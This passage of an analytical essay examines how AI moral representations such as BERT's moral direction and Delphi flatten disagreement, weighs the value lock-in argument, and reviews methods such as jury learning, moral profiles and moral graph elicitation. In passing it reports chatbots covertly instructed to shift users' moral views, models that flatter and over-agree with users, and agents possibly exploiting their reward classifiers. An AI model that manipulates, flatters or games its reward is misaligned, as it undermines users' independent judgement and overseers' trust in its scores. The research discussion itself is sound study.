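The loss function can act as a majority vote even when the dataset keeps every verdict. Suppose 60% of the verdicts on an action are approvals, recorded as 1, and the rest are disapprovals, recorded as −1. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 0.2. If it minimises the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 1, which gives an average absolute error of 0.8, compared with 0.96 for a prediction of 0.2. Both models train on all the verdicts, but only the squared-error model's prediction reflects the disagreement.

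### Meat and guns on BERT's scale

BERT's score of −0.6 for eating meat means that the phrase lies six-tenths as far along the moral direction as killing people. The score is not an average of people's opinions, because nobody trained BERT on verdicts. If it were a human score, it would mean that 80% of people said no.

| Action | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
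| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

BERT's scores put eating meat almost level with cannibalism, whereas both groups of participants put the two far apart. Few vegetarians would rate them so similarly either, so the score for eating meat probably does not represent a vegetarian's opinion. It may reflect words that often appear near "meat", such as words about slaughter or disease. A representation can therefore contain a definite position on a contested question that neither group of participants shares. We cannot infer from the score what the people who wrote BERT's training text thought about meat.

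Schramowski and colleagues point out that BERT's low scores for guns match the local study. BERT and the students both scored −0.7 for having a gun in self-defence, but this agreement is probably a coincidence. Compared with simply having a gun, adding "to defend myself" raised the students' score by 0.2 and the online participants' by 0.4, since people treated self-defence as a reason in favour, but it lowered BERT's by 0.3. A developer who checked only the self-defence phrase could wrongly conclude that BERT had captured the students' view.

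The students and the online participants disagreed about guns (−0.7 versus 0.0), but this doesn't establish that nationality was the reason, because the groups also differed in how the researchers recruited them and where they answered the questions.

### Thresholds and second-hand labels

A text filter that blocks phrases scoring below a threshold can make different decisions depending on whose scores the developer uses. Schramowski and colleagues tried thresholds of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in their filter. BERT's score for eating meat falls below all three. The phrase would pass at all three with the online participants' score, and at −0.5 and 0 with the students' score. Even one student's answer can change the result. With 29 students, one changed answer moves a score by 0.07, which is enough to raise an action from −0.52, which the −0.5 threshold blocks, to −0.45, which it allows.

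More accurate opinion data would not settle where a developer should put the threshold. Fraser and colleagues doubt that a 70/30 split in opinion is any guide to how a machine should act. They mention a large study in which most people preferred that a self-driving car hit an overweight person rather than an athlete, and they think nobody should program this preference into a car.

Any remaining disagreement can disappear when developers use one model to label data for another. Suppose a model gives "okay" a probability of 0.6 for each of 10,000 new sentences about eating meat, and the developers record the most probable label each time. The new dataset contains 10,000 labels of "okay" and none of "wrong". The next model's developers would see apparent unanimity, and collecting more labels in the same way would strengthen that impression. They could recover the disagreement only from the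 original annotators' verdicts, if someone had kept them.

### Delphi's two verdicts on abortion

A verdict fixed by training can still change when developers update the model. Fraser and colleagues report that an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". They cite a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. Each version of Delphi gave one side's answer without acknowledging the disagreement.

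American opinion on abortion is unlikely to have reversed between the two versions, so at least one of the answers was a poor summary of it. We can't tell which from the survey, because its question was about the law, and somebody can think abortion is wrong and still oppose a ban. The word "baby" also favours one side of the dispute, and either version might have given a different answer if the wording had been "ending a pregnancy".

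The reversal also doesn't show why Delphi's answer changed. The developers had released updates to stop it from giving racist and sexist verdicts, and the new answer could have been deliberate or a side effect. Users of version 1.0.4 could not have known from the answer alone that Delphi had previously given the opposite one.

### The argument for value lock-in

Value lock-in is the lasting entrenchment of one set of values so that later correction becomes unlikely. Delphi's reversal shows that a single model's verdict need not last. The argument that AI could nonetheless lock in values for a whole society has four premises:

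1. Many people use the same few models, so the values in one model reach a large population.
2. The models influence their users' values.
3. What those users write, and how they rate answers, becomes training data for later models.
4. The values in the models change too slowly to keep up with good reasons for changing them.

If all four are true, each cycle reinforces the views that were common when developers trained the first models and makes the alternatives rarer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs that a population could converge on this way.

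The first premise is clearly true of general chatbots but much less true of dedicated moral representations, since most systems that used Delphi or BERT's moral direction were research prototypes. The evidence for the other premises also comes from chatbots and simulations, and none of it measures what happens when a moral score filters what people read.

### Do chatbots change people's moral views?

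An experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) directly supports the second premise. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot. After the persuasive conversations, ratings became stricter or more lenient, as intended, with effect sizes between 0.7 and 1.6, rising to between 1.0 and 2.1 two weeks later. The control conversations produced no change. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally convincing.

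These are large effects for short conversations, though experiments with so few people often overestimate effects. The persuasion did not change how much punishment people thought an act deserved. The main limitation of this evidence for the lock-in argument is that the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. A control chatbot without that instruction changed nobody's ratings, which suggests that discussing moral views with a chatbot does not automatically change them.

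*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tests a longer exposure. In its first study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that the researchers had also deliberately programmed to reason from either duties or overall consequences. The researchers measured the participants' moral leanings again two weeks later.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to testing a loop. In experiments with 1,401 participants, interacting with AI systems amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did, partly because the AI systems amplified the biases they learned and partly because of how people regarded AI. But the experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and people may revise a guess about a face more easily than a belief about abortion.

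AI influence can also weaken fixed beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The second premise therefore supports lock-in only if the influence mostly favours views people already hold.

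### Do users' words come back to them?

Qiu, He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how the third premise could lead to false certainty. One AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity from noisy observations. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

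The group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the left side of the inequality is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21 and the group settles on an error. The trust required for an error looks very low, but the researchers caution that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer and that everybody keeps getting evidence about it, and people may not agree on either assumption when a value is contested.

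In a simulation by the same researchers, 100 agents repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the agents' own opinions. The same small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played all the agents and the authority. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the agents converged close to one end of the range of opinion. The simulation illustrates the mechanism well, but the agents received no new evidence and had instructions about how far to trust the authority. Real users also differ from one another far more than copies of one model do.

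The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. The results were mixed:

- Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.
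- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the version changes they could test. Some of the other measures did not show this for one of the three.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed a decline associated with version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Qiu, He and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at some tasks and so attract more conversations about them. Variety of concepts is also a poor measure of agreement. Two people who argue for and against abortion use many of the same concepts, so a society could discuss fewer topics and still disagree about them just as much. The third premise is plausible, since developers train on people's preferences, but this study does not show that the returning data narrows anyone's values.

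### What happens when revision is slow

The fourth premise has support from a simulation by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Each user has a personal assistant that keeps a model of the user's values. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's model of them, and E the values that best suit current conditions. At each step,

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
change in M = λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls the user towards M with strength α, while experience pulls the user towards E with strength w. The assistant updates M at rate λ. The full simulation adds random exploration and the influence of friends. If E drifts at a steady speed, the two equations imply that the user ends up (1 + α/λ)/w steps behind E. With w at its default of 0.05, the lag is 20(1 + α/λ) steps.

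| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's updating rate (λ) | User's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 220 |

An assistant that updates slowly holds its user far back, but quick updating keeps the harm small. In simulations of a sudden change in conditions, recovery times also rose sharply when influence was strong and updating was slow. The user is unlikely to notice, because the gap between V and M depends only on the drift and the updating rate, so an assistant that holds its user back a lot seems as agreeable as one that hardly does.

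These results follow from the assumption that the assistant pulls people towards their past values. An assistant that raised new objections could have the opposite effect. The two equations describe a delay rather than permanent lock-in, since V eventually reaches E if conditions stop changing. Tomašev and colleagues describe a strongly influenced population (α = 0.5) as trapped after an extreme shock, but they followed it for only 120 steps. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations suggest that half of the gap would close about every 90 steps, so the population may have been recovering slowly.

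The simulation also counts any adaptation to current conditions as success. If a society became crueller, a user who resisted would score badly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be a moral duty and say they make no ethical claims.

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, gives a reason why faster updating might not be enough. She argues that ethics is always a work in progress, and that a system which infers values from observed behaviour is likely to reinforce the status quo because isolated acts of civil disobedience or moral courage are too rare for it to recognise their significance. She also fears that people who leave moral questions to machines will lose the ability to think about them. In that case, users' values would stop improving even if an assistant tracked them perfectly. Her argument is philosophical, and she offers no measurements of such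 a decline.

### ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used language models as substitutes for people of the past, because nobody can run an experiment on centuries of moral change. They trained 18 versions of Llama 3 on 38 gigabytes of historical text, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the 13th to the 21st. They represented each model's values as 19 numbers, calculated from its answers to a questionnaire.

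In one of the project's tests, an AI assistant and a model simulating a human influence each other over nine steps, each representing a century. The assistant learns from the human model's preferences, and the researchers then train the human model on the assistant's output while also moving it towards the next century. The score is higher when the human model's values resemble those of later centuries.

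An assistant that relearned people's current values at every step scored 38.65 with one training method and 36.65 with another. The best method for forecasting values from past trends scored 38.96. The researchers call these results exploratory, and the differences are too small to favour forecasting. The main results don't include a run without an AI, so they can't show how much an assistant slows moral change.

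The historical models in *ProgressGym* are weak stand-ins for historical people, and the paper acknowledges that they have limited ability to reflect how values changed. They were built from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so even the 13th-century model may contain modern moral ideas. The historical text is over 99.9% English and comes from people whose writing survived, which excludes most medieval peasants. Using similarity to later centuries as a measure of progress also assumes that values improved over time. *ProgressGym* is more useful for comparing methods of keeping a model up to date than as evidence that lock-in will happen.

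### Replacement, competition and older institutions

A good objection to the fourth premise is that developers replace their models too often for any values to become fixed, and Delphi's change of verdict on abortion supports it. But a new model often inherits from an old one. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) lists some of the ways, including starting from an earlier model's weights and reusing its data. It adds that models with high benchmark scores are used more, so more later models derive from them. If a benchmark rewards the majority label on eating meat, replacement could spread that label further. Users' text also enters the next model at each replacement, so frequent replacement speeds up the loop in the third premise, although it weakens the fourth.

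Competition between developers should help too, since people can move to a model with different values, but models with different values may still share a tendency. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading models commonly flatter their users and agree with them too readily. Such answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI. This could leave each person more certain of the view they already had on meat or guns, rather than pushing everyone towards the same view.

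Qiu, He and colleagues argue that personalised models would likewise replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their formula suggests that the small ones form less easily. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be greater than 1. At least one side would therefore have to trust the other more than itself, whereas with a hundred users a trust of 0.1 is enough.

Institutions entrenched values long before AI existed. Slavery lasted for centuries with the support of laws, churches and markets, so the relevant comparison for AI is with the institutions it joins or replaces. Glickman and Sharot's study is some evidence that AI can amplify biases more than human interaction does, but it compared AI with other participants, not with a school or a church. Entrenchment can also be desirable, as when a constitution makes it very hard to bring slavery back. An American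 who objects to a state's abortion law can vote or campaign against it, whereas Delphi's users had no vote on either of its verdicts.

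## Representations that keep disagreement, and who decides

A developer who wants a moral representation to keep a disagreement, such as the one about eating meat, can, for example, have it store a prediction of each annotator's verdict instead of the majority's. This does not settle who should decide what a system does when the verdicts conflict, since a company could predict everybody's verdict accurately and still make every decision itself. Giving an elected assembly the authority to decide would not guarantee that the disagreement is kept either, because the assembly could vote for a single score that leaves out the minority's view.

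### Juries of simulated annotators

The simplest model of disagreement predicts how annotators will split, for example that 40% would call a comment toxic and 60% would not. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a developer also needs to know who disagrees and why. If the comment is about transgender people and most of the 40% are transgender, the developer may have good reason to give their view more weight.

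Their method predicts each annotator's verdict separately, much as a film website predicts what each customer will enjoy:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
2. The developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
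4. It returns the result of the median jury and reports how much the juries differed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that women rate a comment 1.4 for toxicity on average, men rate it 0.8, and the website removes anything that scores 1 or more. A jury of six women and six men would give it an average of about 1.1, so the website would remove it, but with three women and nine men the average would fall to about 0.95 and the comment would stay up.

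Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments on a scale from 0 to 4. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries of annotators for a toxicity filter. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the representation of non-White people and 31.5 times that of non-binary people, compared with the dataset's default juries. The new juries changed 14% of the filter's decisions, so the choice of annotators matters, but the experiment didn't test whether the new decisions were better.

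Predicted ratings for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that predicts the same rating for everybody. An error of 0.62 is still large when 0 means harmless and 1 means slightly toxic. Averaging over a jury cancels some of this error, though Gordon and colleagues note that the method works less well when errors affect most jurors.

A comment still gets one verdict. The advantage over an ordinary majority vote is that the developer has to state whose votes produced the verdict and can look up who dissented.

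### Predicting individual moral labels

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) applied a similar idea to moral labels. They used the same 35,108 tweets as Park and colleagues, but kept the labels of all 23 annotators instead of the majority's. For each moral foundation, their model predicts whether a given annotator would say that a tweet expresses the virtue, the vice or neither.

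The simpler version of the model computes three scores from the tweet, one for each label, and adds the annotator's own adjustments:

**l**′ᵢⱼ = **l**ᵢ + **b**ⱼ,

where **l**ᵢ is the list of scores for tweet i and **b**ⱼ contains annotator j's tendency to choose each label. Suppose a tweet scores 1.0 for the virtue of authority, 0.2 for the vice and 1.3 for neither. The model predicts "neither" for an annotator with no adjustments. For one who readily sees respect for authority and has an adjustment of 0.5 for the virtue, that score rises to 1.5 and the prediction changes. A more complex version learns a full set of weights for each annotator, so that the same person can react differently to different kinds of tweet.

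The table gives each model's macro F1 score, which counts the three labels equally however rare they are. A perfect model would score 100.

| Foundation | No information about the annotator | Adjustments for each annotator | Full weights for each annotator | Gain from full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
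| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The gains were largest for purity and authority, two of the three foundations on which the annotators agreed least. If the disagreement had been random, knowing who the annotator was would not have helped, so the annotators must have differed in consistent ways.

Those differences need not be moral. An annotator who interprets the instructions strictly will label few tweets as about purity, whatever their own view of purity. The model also has weights only for these 23 people, so it could not predict a new user's labels until that user had labelled some tweets.

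### Five agents and a moral profile

*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (Dognin, Rios and colleagues, 2024) uses a person's values to decide what a chatbot should tell them. Each user has a moral profile, a list of numbers for how strongly they hold each of five values.

They trained one classifier per value on judgements from Social Chemistry. Each classifier estimates the probability that a text is acceptable under its value, with neutral judgements counted as acceptable. They then trained five copies of a chat model with 12 billion weights, using a different classifier's score as the reward for each copy. When a user asks a question, all five "moral agents" answer it, and an aggregator model combines their answers into one reply meant to suit the user's profile. They trained the aggregator on about 91,000 examples based on the Moral Integrity Corpus.

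| Value | Starting model's answers that conform | Moral agent's answers that conform |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Sanctity | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% |
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% |

These percentages come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards, so they would also rise if the agents had learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. They don't show whether the five agents have different outlooks. To find out, the researchers would have had to check whether, for example, the care agent does worse than the loyalty agent on loyalty.

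Dognin and colleagues tested the whole system with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. Their system scored highest, and they conclude that it is better aligned with human values. But they had trained the aggregator to reproduce reference answers from this corpus, while the rival models had seen a few examples at most. When an ordinary chat model combined the five agents' answers instead, it scored lowest. The advantage therefore probably came from training on the corpus, not from the agents. Word overlap is also a poor measure of moral agreement, since "you should report her" and "you should not report her" share nearly all their words.

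### The same action under two profiles

The experiments did not compare replies to one question under different profiles, so this example is invented. A cashier has seen a friend at work take money from the till and asks a chatbot whether to report her. The system scores each possible answer by

Σᵢ cᵢ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is how well the answer satisfies value i and cᵢ is the weight of that value in the user's profile. Value Kaleidoscope's formula for a verdict is also a weighted sum, but there the model supplies the weights. Sanctity has no weight for either user here.

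| Value | "Report her" | "Say nothing" | Weight for user A | Weight for user B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fairness | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Loyalty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Authority | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For user A, reporting the friend scores 0.72 and saying nothing scores 0.44. For user B, the scores are 0.35 and 0.72. The chatbot therefore advises A to report the theft and B to keep quiet, and the developer can use the scores to explain the difference. A developer who stored only the average verdict could not have tailored the advice to each user or explained it this way.

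### Stereotypes, third parties and shared decisions

Such methods may stereotype people. Jury learning tries to avoid this by modelling individuals, and its interface shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group. However, most annotators in its dataset rated only about 20 comments, and the model fills the gaps with information about their groups. Its predictions are therefore most likely to be stereotypes for the people it has the least data about.

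*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines whether these models predict less accurately for annotators who give fewer answers or more unusual ones. If they do, a method meant to protect dissenters would represent them least accurately. Asking users about their own views is safer than guessing from their age or race. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Orlikowski and others that found the gains from modelling annotators often come from capturing individual habits instead of patterns shared by a demographic group.

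A more serious objection is that a personal profile can excuse harm to other people. Suppose the manager has blamed another cashier for the missing money, and that cashier may lose her job if user B says nothing. The calculation uses only B's profile. The cashier's interests count under fairness, which B weights at 0.1.

A developer could first remove every answer that allows serious harm to somebody else, and use the profile only to choose among the rest. This treats rights as claims that resist aggregation, which is how Gabriel (2020) describes them in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. This filter would help the innocent cashier. But somebody has to decide what counts as serious harm, and in the disputes about abortion and meat, people disagree about whether a fetus or an animal has such claims at all.

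Profiles also can't settle decisions that people share. Suppose the shop has an accounting agent that must decide whether to report the theft. If it averages the two users' scores, saying nothing wins by 0.58 to 0.54. If three staff members have A's profile and two have B's, reporting wins by 0.57 to 0.55. The agent keeps everyone's values separate until the last step, but the outcome still depends on how many people hold each view and on the rule for combining them. Better profiles can't settle who has the authority to decide how those views are combined.

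### Voting with learned preferences

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed to let models of people's preferences vote. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die whichever way it goes. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the victims' number, age, gender, health and species.
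2. Learn a model of each voter's preferences from those comparisons.
3. Combine the individual models into one that approximates the preferences of all the voters.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to work out how people would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule.

The implemented version models a voter's utility for an outcome as a weighted sum of the outcome's features plus random variation. The probability that the voter prefers outcome a to outcome b is Φ(μₐ − μ_b), where μ is the weighted sum and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a voter gives a weight of 0.5 to each person spared and no weight to anything else, μ is 1 higher for sparing four people than for sparing two, so she chooses to spare four about 84% of the time.

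The data covered 1,303,778 voters and 18,254,285 comparisons, an average of about 14 per voter. The researchers suggest a few dozen, so many of the individual models must be rough.

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their model, the option with the highest μ wins, or at least ties, under all the common rules.

The result applies to the combined model, not to the voters themselves. Suppose 40 voters rank three options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. A wins under a rule that counts only first choices. B wins under a rule that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, with 125 points against 95 for C and 80 for A. Once a single model gives each option one utility, the rules must pick the same winner. Most of the conflict between voters is therefore gone by the end of step 3,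 before the vote takes place.

The researchers would use the vote only when no technical measure can avoid the dilemma and no legal rule can settle it. This is a sensible restriction for cars. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists other possible uses for automated ethical decisions, including kidney exchange and assistance to judges. Noothigattu and colleagues discuss a kidney study in which 289 online workers compared types of patient, and they point out that its method can mislead. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable.

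### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, argues against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into machines, even though this might avoid the unjust results that a vote can produce. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality. Even if one did, its supporters could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Using the theory to govern a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who disagree. He concludes that we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

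One approach Gabriel discusses is to look for an overlapping consensus, such as the support for human rights across different moral traditions. He notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance about what an AI system should do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics also agree less than they seem to. A 2019 review of 84 documents found convergence on principles such as fairness and transparency, but people interpreted them differently, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

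Another approach uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people. The weakness is that a philosopher has to work out what people behind the veil would choose, and two philosophers may well reach different answers.

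His remaining approach is social choice, combining people's views by a fair procedure. He doubts that a system could do this continuously, because individuals' preferences are often inconsistent and Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no rule for combining rankings meets every reasonable condition. He is more hopeful about voting and public debate on the basic principles. People who have voted for a principle have actually endorsed it, whereas the veil of ignorance shows only what they would endorse. But a vote needs rules about who may vote, and voting on those rules would raise the same question.

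Gabriel says that AI may need limits on oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. I think he is right, but his argument has a gap. If most people in a country support a practice, somebody else has to judge that it is oppressive, and its supporters will not see that judgement as fair.

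### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to avoid both averaging and choosing experts in advance. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, asks people which of two values is wiser in a particular situation:

1. A chatbot that runs on GPT-4 asks what an AI system should consider when it answers a difficult question. The participant chooses one of three: a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework, or somebody who asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.
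2. The chatbot asks about the participant's own choices until it can write a "values card", which lists what the person pays attention to when acting on the value. Two people who both say "honesty" may get different cards, one about qualifying claims to fit the evidence and the other about speaking from the heart.
3. GPT-4 writes short stories in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether that person became wiser.
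4. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.

The researchers rank the values with PageRank, a method Google made famous for ranking web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than an arrow from a low-ranked value. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the support for A also helps D.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The process also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two exercises modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which members of the public wrote and voted on principles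 for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise that project's principles as vague, and one of them, "The AI should always do the right thing", supports their criticism.

These are good results on divisive subjects, but part of the agreement comes from changing the question. Participants considered how to advise someone who is thinking about an abortion, not whether abortion is wrong, and people who disagree about abortion can agree that the adviser should listen. The chatbot treats "Abortion is murder" as a slogan and looks for a personal value behind it, but somebody who says this may simply believe that abortion kills a person. That belief is about the fetus, not about what the speaker attends to when making choices, so it doesn't fit naturally on a card.

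GPT-4 may also have influenced the votes, because the researchers instructed it to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge this risk. Showing half of the participants a story with the opposite change would help test for this influence.

When participants chose which values suited their question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The paper presents this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are so general that they suit almost anything.

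Among people who said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by vote count. The method can therefore give weight to relevant experience without anyone naming the experts first, though this evidence covers only one value on one question.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further. Gabriel and the three researchers behind the moral graph are co-authors. The paper argues that a ranking of preferences loses people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, the rankings look like a difference in taste, although each group has arguments that the other could answer. The paper proposes storing values in a structured form that includes such reasons,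 but describes this approach as still mostly theoretical.

### People and animals without a vote

None of these methods includes everyone whom the decisions affect. In each case, somebody also decided in advance which disagreements could influence the result.

| Method | Whose views count | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Annotators who fit the developer's description | The developer, and whoever chose which characteristics to record |
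| Moral profiles | The user | The researchers who chose the five values and trained the classifiers |
| Voting on Moral Machine data | Visitors to one website | Lawmakers, and the researchers who chose the features |
| Overlapping consensus | People whose traditions or institutions are part of the discussion | Whoever interprets the shared principles |
| Veil of ignorance | Imaginary people | The philosopher who describes their situation |
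| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 Americans | The researchers who defined a value and wrote GPT-4's instructions |

The researchers' choice of features can matter as much as the votes. The system can learn to sacrifice men before women in a car accident only if the researchers include gender as a feature, no matter how people vote.

Even a larger sample would not include children, animals or future people. One of the moral graph's three questions was about how to make a ten-year-old behave, but the method had no way to count the child's view separately from those of adults. In the Moral Machine data, animals appear as possible victims but cannot vote. People born in 2100 may have to live with values that today's voters choose.

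People could vote on behalf of animals, but someone would have to decide how many votes the animals get. If every farmed animal had one vote, animals would easily outnumber people, and the result of a vote on eating meat would depend on whoever cast the animals' votes. If animals had none, their suffering would count only as much as human voters cared about it. A vote cannot settle this fairly, since its result would depend on who was allowed to vote. Gabriel similarly says that social choice seems unable to settle questions about standing, meaning whose interests count. The veil of ignorance could include a pig's interests only if the philosopher using it first decides that the people behind the veil might turn out to be pigs.
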